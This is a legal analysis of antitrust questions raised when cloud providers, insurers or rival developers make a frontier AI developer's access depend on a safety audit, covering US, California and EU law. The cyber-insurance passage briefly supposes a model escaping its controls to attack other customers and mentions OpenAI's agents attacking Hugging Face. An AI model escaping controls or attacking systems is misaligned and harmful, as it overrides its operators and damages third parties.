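Businesses spent an estimated $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Some of the largest providers own parts of AI developers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of cooperation between AI companies, reports that Microsoft has a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, with rights to intellectual property until 2032 and a share of revenue until 2030. It also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

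| Provider | Share of cloud spending | Interest in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 26% | Amazon owns part of Anthropic |
| Microsoft Azure | 19% | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI |
| Google Cloud | 16% | Google trains Gemini |
| Oracle | 4% | Mainly a supplier |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4% | Alibaba trains Qwen |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | Trains Grok |
| Anthropic | 2% | Trains Claude |
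| CoreWeave | 2% | Mainly a supplier |

No cloud provider has a market share close to what courts normally treat as a monopoly. In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough. AWS has 26%, down from 29% a year earlier. The three largest providers together have 61%, but courts generally do not let a plaintiff combine independent firms' shares to prove that one of them is a monopolist.

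D would say that these figures cover the wrong market, because they include ordinary business computing. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's estimate that AI-specific services make up about a third of the total. Providers' shares of that third could be quite different. For example, if everything CoreWeave sells is for AI, its 2% of the whole market is about 6% of the AI part. A narrower market might therefore help or hurt D. The article also lists CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius among the fastest-growing smaller providers, and the defendant would point to them as alternatives.

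D might reply that it can't switch providers because it wrote its software for one provider's chips. If switching delayed its next model by three months, D would lose about $125 million at the earlier estimate of $42 million a month. The loss would be severe, but it wouldn't prove monopoly power unless switching were as hard for many other buyers.

### Providers that compete with their customers

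Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a supply chain in which companies provide chips, data and computing power to the developers that train models. They write that in a competitive market, each layer would have several rivals, none operating on more than one layer. Google, however, designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains models. If it refused to serve D, it might gain some of D's customers, so a court would have more reason to doubt its explanation.

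A cloud provider's possible gain from excluding D depends on its financial interest in competing developers. Suppose D's exclusion moved $100 million of annual profit to one of them. If that developer were Google's own AI business, Google would keep all of it. If it were OpenAI, Microsoft's 27% stake would give it about $27 million, not counting its share of OpenAI's revenue. A provider with no financial interest in any developer would gain nothing and would lose D as a customer, which makes its safety explanation easier to believe.

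A provider would damage its case by exempting its own models. If it refuses D because uncertified models are dangerous, but runs its own uncertified model in the same data centers, it seems not to believe the reason it gives. Exempting a developer it partly owns would raise much the same doubt. The provider could answer that it already knows its own model and needs outside reports only on other developers' models. That answer has some merit, but the usual reason for an outside audit is that developers should not vouch for themselves.

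Even clear favoritism would not be enough to establish a Section 2 violation, because a company without a monopoly may generally favor its own products. D might claim that Google was using its position in cloud computing to gain power over AI models, but the Court said in *Trinko* that this theory requires a dangerous probability of monopolizing the second market. D could hardly show such a probability as long as OpenAI, Anthropic and others compete strongly with Gemini.

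### A certification clause is also an agreement

A provider's right to refuse customers does not protect every contract it makes with those it accepts. In *United States v. A. Schrader's Son* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between a manufacturer that states its wishes and stops dealing with those who ignore them, and one that binds its customers by express or implied agreement. A cloud contract that requires a developer to hold a certificate is an agreement, so Section 1 applies to it whether or not the provider has a monopoly. Because the agreement is vertical, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason.

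The strength of D's argument depends heavily on the scope of the clause. A narrow clause might require the customer to pass an audit each year. This restricts only the developer that signs it, and D could avoid it by buying computing power elsewhere. A broader clause might forbid customers to resell computing power to uncertified developers or to offer those developers' models in their own products. D has a much better argument against the broader clause, even though it never signed it, because the clause would take away suppliers and sales that D could otherwise have found for itself.

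Under *Ohio v. American Express*, D would have to prove harm to competition in a defined market, which could be the market for computing power or the market for AI models. It would need evidence that developers were paying more or getting less in the first, or that customers had fewer good models to choose from or paid higher prices in the second. Losing one developer out of a dozen might not measurably affect customers, but losing the only one that sells comparable models at half the price might affect them substantially.

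D's case is harder if the provider removes it from an online marketplace where businesses buy access to models. The provider might argue that the marketplace, like a credit-card network, makes each sale to a developer and a buyer at the same time. If the court agreed, D would have to show harm across developers and buyers taken together. Renting out chips involves only one group of customers, so the ordinary approach should apply there.

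If D proved such harm, the provider could argue that certification protects its other customers and helps businesses trust the models it hosts. D would then look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same aims, perhaps isolated hardware, or permission to train its model but not to offer it to the public until an auditor had examined it. The provider would be in a stronger position if it had tested such options and found them inadequate than if it had never considered them.

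### Similar rules at several providers

If AWS, Microsoft and Google each introduced the same certification rule within two months, D would have far fewer providers to choose from, but three similar decisions are not an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because each company had obvious reasons of its own to stay in its territory. Cloud providers might also adopt the same rule independently, because their insurers demand certificates or a government rule makes them screen customers.

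To show more than parallel conduct, plaintiffs look for evidence that the companies' decisions make little sense unless they were acting together. Suppose D spends $800 million a year on computing power and the provider keeps a quarter of that as profit. If the provider alone refused D, it would lose $200 million a year, and D could buy from one of the other two. A provider that wanted to remove D from the market for AI models would therefore gain little unless the others refused as well.

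The calculation does not prove a conspiracy. If the provider believed that D's model had a 1% chance each year of causing an incident that would cost the provider $20 billion, its expected loss would also be $200 million a year, and it would be sensible for the provider to refuse D on its own. D's lawyers would want to know whether the provider made such an estimate before it acted or only after D sued.

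Other useful evidence would include meetings shortly before the announcements, identical wording that no public standard explains, and a shared starting date. An email in which one provider promises to refuse D if the others do would be stronger evidence than any of these. The regular meetings under the White House Accord, which Google signed, would be an obvious place for D to look. But companies may lawfully meet to discuss safety, and an opportunity to agree does not show that they agreed.

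The providers might also coordinate through a third party, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The third party is the hub and deals separately with each competitor. An agreement among the competitors themselves, even an unspoken one, forms the rim. Without a rim there are only separate vertical agreements, which courts judge more leniently.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* shows how a plaintiff can prove the rim. A cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they require cinemas showing a film after its first run to charge at least 25 cents and not show it in a double feature. A distributor that imposed these terms alone risked losing business to the others, and each knew from the letter that the rest had received the same demand. The Supreme Court held that knowing the plan required joint action and taking part in it was enough.

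In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a retailer that persuaded toy manufacturers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The manufacturers were reluctant to give up a growing source of sales unless their competitors did too, and the retailer passed assurances between them.

A certification body could become the hub in the same way. Selling its services to each provider separately would not be unusual. But suppose it sent all three providers a letter that named them all, asked each to stop serving uncertified developers on March 1, and said the plan would fail unless everyone joined. If all three then stopped on that date, D would have a case much like *Interstate Circuit*. The case would be even stronger if one of D's larger rivals had asked the body to write the letter.

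### Project Glasswing

A developer can also restrict access to its own model. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organizations use Mythos Preview to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. Anthropic described the model as far more capable than any public system at the time. AI Central reports that an April 2026 ProMarket analysis argued that the arrangement, in which members share sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to the model, could violate Section 1. The analysis also noted that AI firms had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

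Anthropic has a reasonable security defense. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a limited release gives the owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them. *Colgate* also supports Anthropic's position, because Anthropic is choosing who may use its own product. A cloud provider that refuses D, by contrast, withholds something D needs to make a competing product.

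*Colgate* does not protect agreements among the members. A security company outside the project could reasonably complain if competitors inside it used Mythos Preview to win customers, or if members helped decide which of their rivals could join. The defense would be more convincing if Anthropic applied published criteria, limited the shared information to security flaws, and widened access as members fixed those flaws. It would be weaker if Anthropic rejected a qualified defender because a member objected.

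### California's new monopolization law

California's COMPETE Act (AB 1776), which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, will prohibit monopolization by a single firm from January 1, 2027. Only the state attorney general and district attorneys can enforce it, so D could complain to them but could not sue under it. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reports that some of the bill's biggest supporters regard it as a hollow victory. The American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* objects that the final text also appears to prevent the attorney general from suing on behalf of cities and other public bodies.

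California's law might still reach a provider that federal law does not. It requires prosecutors to prove "substantial market power" but does not define the phrase, according to the National Law Review's *California's Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026). A court could decide that it covers firms with less power than a federal monopolist. Courts must also treat interpretations of other antitrust laws as "at most instructive", so a California judge would have some room to depart from *Trinko*. But Newsom's signing message called for penalizing "clear wrongdoing" without creating needless uncertainty for legitimate businesses, so a provider with a 26% market share and a sincere safety rule does not seem an obvious first target.

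Another California law, AB 325, could help D more directly if several providers refused to serve D. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs who allege a conspiracy under California's antitrust statute in state court need not plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. They must still plead plausible facts that suggest a conspiracy. D might therefore get access to the providers' internal emails in a case that a federal judge would have dismissed under *Twombly*.

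### Developer D against one provider and against three

Suppose first that AWS alone refuses to serve D without a certificate. D would probably lose under both Section 1 and Section 2, even if AWS's standard were badly designed. Under Section 2, a 26% share of the broad market falls well short of monopoly power, and other providers sell the same kind of service. Under Section 1, a flat refusal involves no agreement with D, and an ordinary audit clause in other customers' contracts does not stop D from buying elsewhere.

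D would have a stronger case if one provider controlled most of the computing power suitable for frontier models, had served D profitably for years, had spare chips and exempted its own model from certification. Those facts would make the case resemble *Aspen Skiing* and *Otter Tail*, though a court would still hesitate to order continued supply. EU law imposes heavier duties than US law on dominant firms and designated gatekeepers.

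Suppose AWS, Microsoft and Google all refuse. If D can show only that their rules are alike, a federal court should dismiss the case. If D also has the certification body's letter, the common date and evidence that each provider would have kept it as a customer had the others done so, the case should go forward. If D then proves an agreement among the three, it could call the refusal a group boycott. As in the case against its rivals, the court's choice of test would depend largely on whether D could find enough suitable capacity elsewhere.

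The remedy would be simpler than in a case against one provider. In *Trinko*, the Court observed that when firms have acted together, a judge can order them to admit the outsider on the same terms as everyone else. That might not help D much, because those terms include having a certificate. D would need the court to strike down the certification rule, or at least the agreement behind it. Even then, each provider could later decide independently to require a certificate, and D might face the same audit without a conspiracy to challenge.

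## Certification required by insurers

An insurer that demands an audit has less power over a developer than a cloud provider does, unless someone else requires the developer to be insured. A developer can usually keep working without liability insurance at its own risk, but it has to stop if it loses its computing power. However, insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, so they can agree on some conditions that would be legally risky for competitors in other industries.

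### When an insurer's condition becomes compulsory

An insurer might offer a developer $100 million of liability cover for $5 million a year, provided the developer passes an audit. The developer can decline, keep the $5 million and pay any claims itself. But if hospitals and banks that pay it $300 million a year will buy only from insured suppliers, it would lose those customers by refusing the audit. A lender can create the same pressure by making insurance a condition of a loan. A legislature can go further and require insurance of every developer that releases a frontier model.

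Without such pressure, D has little reason to insure against a catastrophe. If D is worth $10 billion and its model causes $50 billion of damage, D can pay at most $10 billion, and the victims bear the other $40 billion. Insurance for that $40 billion would protect the victims rather than D's owners, so D is unlikely to buy it voluntarily.

The frontier AI laws in Illinois, California and New York do not require developers to carry liability insurance. For now, any pressure to buy it has to come from customers and lenders, whose contracts are mostly confidential.

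### What insurers exclude and what they sell

In late 2025, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related risks from ordinary business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays a Financial Times report. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude every claim arising from the use of any kind of AI. AIG warned Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably become more common. Such a filing lets an insurer exclude AI but does not require it to.

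The incidents behind this caution were fairly small. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* mentions a discount that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger, and a deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup millions. Insurers can handle losses of that size if they happen independently. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that insurers worry more about correlated losses. If a thousand policyholders use the same model and it fails for all of them in one week, an insurer can't rely on the premiums of unaffected customers to pay the claims.

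In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US industry, also introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should encourage good risk management instead of excluding AI. Insurers that did this could come to require audits, whereas an insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask for one.

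A few firms sell insurance tied to a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, insures AI agents that meet its AIUC-1 standard. It has advertised limits of up to $50 million, which is 5% of the $1 billion in property damage that Illinois treats as catastrophic. The standard is aimed mainly at companies that sell AI agents to businesses, so a certificate would provide little information about a frontier developer's internal models.

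Frontier developers have apparently bought some outside insurance, though much less than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement that year. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. A developer that insures itself in this way does not have to meet an outside insurer's audit conditions.

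### How the McCarran-Ferguson Act works

For 75 years American courts treated insurance as a matter for the states, outside interstate commerce. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in a case against nearly 200 fire insurers, which had allegedly fixed premiums and used boycotts to force other insurers to join them. States feared losing their power to tax and regulate the industry, and Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act within a year, as the Court explained in *St. Paul Fire & Marine Insurance Co. v. Barry* (1978).

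The Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), can protect an agreement among insurers from the Sherman Act. Insurers that jointly require a certificate would have to pass three tests:

1. **The practice is part of "the business of insurance".** Courts ask whether it transfers or spreads a policyholder's risk, whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether only firms in the insurance industry take part.
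2. **State law regulates that business.** This is easy to show. A state that prohibits unfair practices and gives officials power to supervise insurers has done enough, even if nobody has approved the particular agreement.
3. **There is no boycott, coercion or intimidation.** If there is, the Sherman Act applies, however thoroughly the state regulates insurance.

The exemption covers insurance activities, not insurance companies. It did not cover insurers' agreements with pharmacies on prescription drug prices, because buying drugs cheaply is not insurance. GAO (2005), the investigative office of Congress, concluded that the exemption covers only ratemaking, other functions unique to insurers, and activities that directly concern the relationship between insurer and insured.

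In 2021 Congress removed most of the exemption for health insurance but left property and casualty insurance alone. D's AI liability policy would be casualty insurance, so the old rules still apply. D might object that insurers often cover unusual risks in the surplus-lines market, where they generally don't need a regulator to approve their prices or wording. That argument would probably fail because the second test is so easy to meet.

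### The Rhode Island doctors

*St. Paul v. Barry* began with a dispute over medical malpractice insurance in Rhode Island, where four companies sold it. In April 1975 the largest, St. Paul, announced that it would no longer renew "occurrence" policies, which cover anything a doctor does during the policy year, even if the patient sues much later. It would sell only "claims-made" policies, which cover claims made while the policy is in force. A doctor who practiced for only one year would need one occurrence policy but several years of claims-made policies.

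Doctors who disliked the change alleged in their complaint that they could not switch insurers because the other three companies had agreed to refuse any type of insurance to anyone St. Paul insured. They said it was virtually impossible to practice without malpractice cover, so they had to accept St. Paul's terms.

The insurers argued that the boycott exception protected only rival insurers and their agents, because these were the main victims in the 1944 case. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed 7–2 and let the doctors' claim proceed. Congress had written "any" agreement to boycott, and the other three companies, which had no part in the original dispute, had helped St. Paul win it by leaving the doctors no other insurer.

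Justice Stewart, dissenting, pointed out that price-fixing can also be described as a refusal to deal except at a uniform price. If every such refusal counted as a boycott, the exception would eliminate the exemption. The majority answered that it was not bringing every antitrust violation within the exception, that an insurer acting alone does not commit a boycott, and that it was not ruling on practices a state compels or specifically authorizes. The decision did not settle when an agreement on terms becomes a boycott.

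### The fight over the standard policy

Fifteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court drew that line by five votes to four in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). The case concerned commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for accidents and similar harm. ISO, then an association of about 1,400 insurers, drafted the forms used for most of these policies, collected data on premiums and claims, and used the data to predict future losses. Most members couldn't afford to keep using a form once ISO stopped providing this support.

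ISO approved two new forms in 1983, one occurrence and one claims-made. Hartford Fire wanted to drop the occurrence form, exclude incidents before a set date, exclude pollution, and count legal defense costs toward the policy limit. The ISO committees outvoted it. According to the complaints, Hartford and three other large insurers then turned to reinsurers, which insure insurers.

The largest American reinsurer took the matter to its trade association, which told ISO that its members would not reinsure policies written on the new forms. A broker told ISO's board that no reinsurer would "break ranks". Many firms in the London market made similar threats. ISO gave in on two points, excluding pollution and adding the cut-off date to the claims-made form. It later also withdrew its support for the old form. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs sued.

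The majority held that a boycott is a refusal to deal in one transaction in order to force terms in another. Justice Scalia illustrated this with Captain Charles Boycott, who managed estates in Ireland in 1880. If his tenants had merely agreed not to renew their leases until he lowered the rents, they would have been bargaining together over the leases. But they also refused unrelated dealings with him, such as selling him food.

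Under this test, reinsurers could jointly refuse to reinsure policies written on a form they disliked, because the terms of those policies determined what the reinsurers would have to pay. But the complaints could be read to allege that some reinsurers had threatened to withdraw all reinsurance from any insurer that used the occurrence form, even for risks written on other forms. That might be a boycott, so most of the claims could proceed. In a qualification that matters for AI, the majority added that a wider refusal might still be legitimate if the insurer's other business affected the risk under the proposed reinsurance contract.

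Justice Souter and three colleagues would have defined boycotts more broadly. They thought it mattered that the primary insurers had recruited reinsurers to put pressure on competitors. The majority thought this irrelevant, because leaders recruit followers in nearly every conspiracy. The majority's test is clearer, but it leaves insurers considerable power, because a joint demand can ruin a customer and still concern only the terms of the policy.

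The London firms also argued that British law allowed what they had done. They lost that argument 5–4 because British law didn't require their conduct, so they could have obeyed the laws of both countries. Reinsurers would therefore not escape American antitrust law just by making an agreement about AI in London. The parties in *Hartford* later settled, and insurers gave up control of ISO.

### Sharing data and wording without refusing cover

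Insurers have a better reason than most competitors to share information. Suppose ten insurers each cover one frontier developer, and each developer has a 1-in-20 chance of a large claim in any year. An insurer alone would see about one claim every 20 years. If the ten combined their records, they would see one about every two years and could set prices with less guesswork. Each could still choose its own price and decide whether to insure a given developer.

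A common policy form can help in a similar way. If every insurer defines "AI incident" differently, buyers can't compare policies and insurers can't combine their claims records. The form might include a clause requiring an annual audit, and each insurer could keep, change or delete that clause.

An agreement among insurers not to sell coverage without the clause is different, because D can no longer find an insurer with other terms. Congress used this distinction when it narrowed the health insurance exemption. Under the U.S. Code, health insurers may still compile historical loss data and develop standard forms together, provided they don't agree to adhere to the forms. That limit doesn't bind AI liability insurers, but they would be prudent to observe it. Under *Hartford*, an agreement on policy terms can be exempt even if it is more than a suggestion, but each insurer's freedom to depart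 from the form would help them if a court found that the exemption did not apply.

Until March 31, 2017, a European Commission regulation automatically exempted qualifying agreements between insurers to compile loss data and to share risks through pools. A pool formed only to cover new risks was exempt for three years whatever its market share, which might have suited AI insurers. The Commission let the regulation expire, so insurers must now assess each agreement themselves under Article 101, with the help of the Commission's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

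### A certificate for D's own policy

Suppose the six insurers willing to cover frontier developers agree not to sell developer D an AI liability policy unless it has a certificate. Cloud providers that made the same kind of agreement would be exposed to a group-boycott claim, but the insurers can probably rely on the insurance exemption.

Requiring the certificate helps the six insurers decide which risks to accept, which is close to the core of insurance. States regulate casualty insurers. The certificate also concerns the risk that the policy would cover, so under *Hartford* the insurers are agreeing on terms, even if D finds them unacceptable. Showing that the audit is expensive and copied from a rival's procedures would not help D establish the boycott exception.

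Using an outside certification body could weaken the insurers' claim that the arrangement is part of the business of insurance. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments and charges were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that this was not the business of insurance, partly because the committee members came from outside the insurance industry. An AI auditor would also come from outside the industry. The six insurers would answer that the chiropractors reviewed bills after the insurer had already accepted the risk, while a certificate helps an insurer decide whether to accept it. That answer is good if the insurers set the condition themselves and merely read the auditor's report, but weaker if the certification body joins the agreement and benefits from the extra business.

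D has a stronger case if the insurers' condition extends beyond the policy. For example, the six might refuse to sell D fire insurance and health insurance for its employees until it accepts their terms for AI liability. Those are the unrelated transactions the Court meant in *Hartford*. A demand that D stop publishing criticism of insurers, or sign an industry pledge unrelated to its insurance claims, would also be hard to defend as a policy term.

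If the federal exemption applies, D could still sue under state antitrust statutes, which the exemption does not displace. The *Hartford* plaintiffs also brought claims under such statutes. D could also complain to a state insurance commissioner, who may be able to reject an unfair condition more quickly than a court.

### Refusing to insure D's cloud provider

Suppose the same insurers also dominate property insurance for data centers. They agree not to insure the buildings of any cloud provider that hosts D until D gets a certificate. The provider has no dispute with the insurers, but it would have to choose between losing one customer and leaving billions of dollars of equipment uninsured. It would probably drop D.

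This looks much more like a boycott. The insurers would be using one company's fire and flood cover to force another company to accept an audit. The safety of the answers D's model writes ordinarily has nothing to do with a data center's risk of fire. The provider would be in a similar position to the Rhode Island doctors, whom three insurers refused to cover because of a disagreement with a fourth.

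The insurers would rely on the qualification in *Hartford*. They might claim that a poorly controlled model could interfere with cooling systems, or that hosting D makes the building a target for sabotage. An engineering report written before the refusal would support this claim, as would a narrower response, such as excluding damage that D's model causes while continuing to insure against fire and storms. If the insurers also refused to cover the provider's buildings where D runs nothing, that would suggest they aimed to pressure D.

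Cyber insurance is a harder case than property insurance. If D's model escaped its controls and attacked the provider's other customers, a cyber insurer might have to pay for the damage. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, insurers could reasonably ask a provider which models it hosts and how it isolates them. A condition that insurers set jointly on those subjects could well count as a term of the cyber policy, although it would affect D almost as much as the property refusal.

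If the insurers lost the exemption, the court would still have to apply ordinary boycott law before finding them liable, and would consider whether the provider could get cover elsewhere. If the six insurers controlled nearly all the available insurance, D and the provider would both have a strong case for applying the per se rule.

### Requiring insurance by law

A statute could require every frontier developer to carry liability insurance. Developers would then have to meet insurers' audit conditions, because a developer that no insurer accepted could not lawfully operate. The main attraction is that an insurer that accepts a careless audit may have to pay the claims, whereas an auditor paid by the developer may lose a client by being strict.

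That incentive extends only as far as the policy limit. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a one-in-ten chance of causing an ordinary $20 million claim. The catastrophe would cause $10 million of harm in an average year. But an insurer with a $50 million limit would expect to pay only $50,000 a year for it, compared with $2 million for the ordinary claims, so it would sensibly focus its audits on the latter. A low compulsory limit could therefore produce many audits of chatbot errors and few serious audits of biological weapons risk.

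A higher limit would correct this only if insurers were willing to sell the cover. A $10 billion requirement would be 200 times the limit AIUC has advertised. If no insurer had enough capital, the statute would in practice ban frontier development. If only two or three did, they would decide which developers could operate.

Insurers would also have to guess what premium to charge. An insurer that put the chance of the $10 billion loss at one in 1,000 might charge $15 million a year. If the true chance were one in 100, its average annual loss would be $100 million, and a single claim could bankrupt it and leave victims unpaid. Overestimating the risk could put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A $200 million premium would take 10% of D's revenue but only 1% of the revenue of a rival with $20 billion, even if D's model were no more dangerous.

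Congress addressed a similar problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators of large reactors buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and share the cost of larger accidents up to a total of about $16 billion. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share a loss. Those companies would also want a say in one another's safety practices, so D's rivals might again help write its audit.

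A legislature could also require insurers to form a pool. After the malpractice dispute began, Rhode Island set up an association to cover doctors and made every insurer that sold personal-injury liability cover in the state share the costs and losses. A pool like this makes insurance available, but it weakens an audit requirement if it has to accept every applicant. To enforce the requirement, the legislature would have to let the pool refuse uncertified developers or charge them much more. It would also need to give refused developers a quick appeal to the insurance regulator, because they would be unable to get cover elsewhere.

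## Private audit requirements under EU competition law

European judges are more willing than American ones to accept that a private rule serves the public interest, but they look closely at who applies the rule and how. Articles 101 and 102 apply to American companies whose conduct has substantial effects in the EU, so D could rely on them if it sells its models there.

### Standards that normally raise no concern

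An agreement on an audit standard will generally be lawful if it meets four conditions in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023):

1. Every competitor in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard.
2. The procedure is transparent, so outsiders learn in good time what work is planned and what the group has decided.
3. Nobody has to comply with the standard.
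4. Everyone can obtain and use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The Commission developed the fourth condition mainly with patents in mind. For an audit, it would mean that D can read the criteria and hire a qualified auditor on the same terms as the developers that wrote the criteria. The standards body would have to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them. This secrecy should be acceptable if the members' own employees can't see the questions either.

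As an exception to open participation, a small group may begin alone to make quick progress, provided that all competitors can take part at the major milestones. Otherwise, even a published standard can favor the group that wrote it. In a 1980s case about X/Open, a group of computer makers, the Commission objected that outsiders could neither influence the standard nor implement it before the group adopted it. The Commission still allowed the agreement because of its benefits. D would suffer the same disadvantage if it first saw the audit criteria after its rivals had spent a year preparing.

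A compulsory audit fails the third condition by definition. The developers must then assess the agreement's legality themselves, although failing the condition neither makes the agreement unlawful nor creates a presumption against it. They would naturally start with market power, because a standard cannot have restrictive effects without it. Two small developers could bind themselves to the same audit with little risk, but the companies that signed the White House Accord would find it much harder to argue that they collectively lack market power.

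The European Commission also warns that the risk rises significantly if members may make only products that comply with the standard, and that such an obligation can sometimes be a restriction by object. It cites agreements under which manufacturers could make and sell only video recorders and cassettes that used Philips's system. An audit obligation usually restricts developers less, because it prescribes how they prove that a model is safe and leaves the design to them. An audit obligation would be more like the Philips agreements if auditors accepted only one type of safety monitor.

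### Excluding a company that refuses the audit

Developers would have much more trouble defending an agreement to exclude D than one that binds only themselves. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company that competed with them and needed bank accounts to operate. One of the banks argued that Akcenta was doing business in Slovakia without the required license. The Court of Justice held that this was irrelevant to whether the agreement restricted competition by object. Public authorities were responsible for enforcing the licensing rules, and the banks could have complained to them.

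D's rivals would have a weaker excuse than the banks. EU law does not require D to pass an audit that its competitors designed, so its rivals could not even accuse it of acting illegally. The dangers of a frontier model are far greater than those of an unlicensed currency exchange, but that doesn't explain why D's competitors should be the ones to decide.

### The public-interest justification

Developers that bind only themselves have a better chance of relying on *Wouters* (2002). In that case, the Dutch bar association had prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the rule restricted competition, since some clients wanted to buy both services from one firm. But it held that the rule did not breach Article 101, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their clients' secrets.

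*Meca-Medina* (2006) is more like an audit case because it involved a test with a pass mark. Two swimmers tested positive for the steroid nandrolone and received four-year bans, which an arbitration panel later reduced to two years. They argued that the permitted level, two nanograms per milliliter of urine, was so low that an innocent athlete could exceed it by eating certain meat.

The Court held that anti-doping rules had a legitimate aim but were still subject to competition law. The rules could be unlawful if the threshold was too low or the penalty too severe. The swimmers lost because they had not shown either.

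To use this reasoning, developers would need a genuine public-interest aim, an audit rule that was necessary to achieve it, and effects on competition that went no further than necessary. Preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon is an obvious public-interest aim. Whether the rule was necessary and proportionate would depend on the details. If a developer's most powerful model failed a test for biological risks, a rule that delayed that model until the developer fixed the problem might be proportionate. A rule that also stopped the developer from selling its older, safer models would be hard to justify.

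One of the justification's two limits is that it is unavailable for restrictions by object, as the Court confirmed in *European Superleague Company* and *International Skating Union* in December 2023. The agreement to exclude D would therefore not qualify, however good its purpose.

It is also unclear whether a group of commercial developers could use the justification. The Dutch bar had a statutory duty to regulate its profession, and the anti-doping rules came from sports governing bodies. Five AI companies with a signed agreement have no comparable role. They would do better to let a body with independent experts set the standard, but judges might still regard the arrangement as competitors regulating themselves.

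### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

Even a restriction by object can qualify for exemption under Article 101(3), but the developers would have to prove that it meets all four conditions.

The first condition is that the agreement produces real benefits. Safety claims that buyers can compare and fewer failures would count, if the developers had evidence for them. A general statement that audits improve trust would not be enough.

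The second condition is that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, and much of the safety argument is hard to fit within it. Suppose European customers spend €5 billion a year on frontier models and a compulsory audit raises prices by 2%, which costs them €100 million. More reliable models save them €60 million. The audit also prevents an expected €500 million of harm to the public each year. If only savings to customers counted, the agreement would fail this condition by €40 million.

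The Commission's chapter on sustainability agreements partly solves this problem. It lets companies count benefits to society, but only the share that goes to customers in the affected market. If those customers would have borne 10% of the public harm, that adds €50 million, for a total of €110 million, and the agreement just passes. The developers would first have to persuade the Commission that AI safety belongs in this chapter, whose examples include climate change and human rights. They would also need credible figures for catastrophes that have never happened.

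Even so, developers have a more promising argument under EU law than in the United States, where the Supreme Court said in 1978 that the engineers should raise their safety concerns with Congress.

Third, the restriction must be indispensable. D would argue that it is not, because buyers could look up which developers have passed an audit, and its rivals could report a dangerous model to the Commission, which can send in its own experts and restrict the model's availability. The rivals' best answer is that an investigation may take months, while a model that carries out cyberattacks can do enormous damage in a week. This might justify a short emergency suspension while the Commission decides, but hardly a permanent exclusion.

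Finally, the agreement must leave real competition in the market. An audit that five of six developers can pass would probably meet this condition, unless the sixth was the only one selling comparable models cheaply.

### Rules for bodies that control access to a market

Companies face the most legal risk when they compete in a market and also decide who may enter it. The Court of Justice has developed rules for this situation mostly in cases about sport.

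Under Greek law, anyone who wanted to organize a motorcycle race needed the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that also organized races and sold sponsorship for them. MOTOE, a nonprofit association, applied for permission to hold races but never got ELPA's consent. In *MOTOE* (2008), the Court held that Greece could not give a competitor this power without limits, obligations or review. The Court did not have to find that ELPA had abused the power.

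*Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013) concerned the Portuguese accountants' body of that name (OTOC), which both approved and sold compulsory training. Accountants had to earn an average of 35 training credits a year, including 12 from courses that only OTOC could offer. Other training providers had to apply to OTOC for approval at least three months before each course and pay a fee, while OTOC's own courses needed no approval. The Court held that such rules restrict competition if they eliminate it from a substantial part of the market and impose discriminatory conditions on the rest. Although the law required OTOC to set up compulsory training, its rules were still subject to competition law because the law did not require it to reserve part of the market for itself.

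An AI standards body could create the same problem by reserving the most important part of each audit for its own staff. It would be safer to let any qualified auditor carry out the whole audit.

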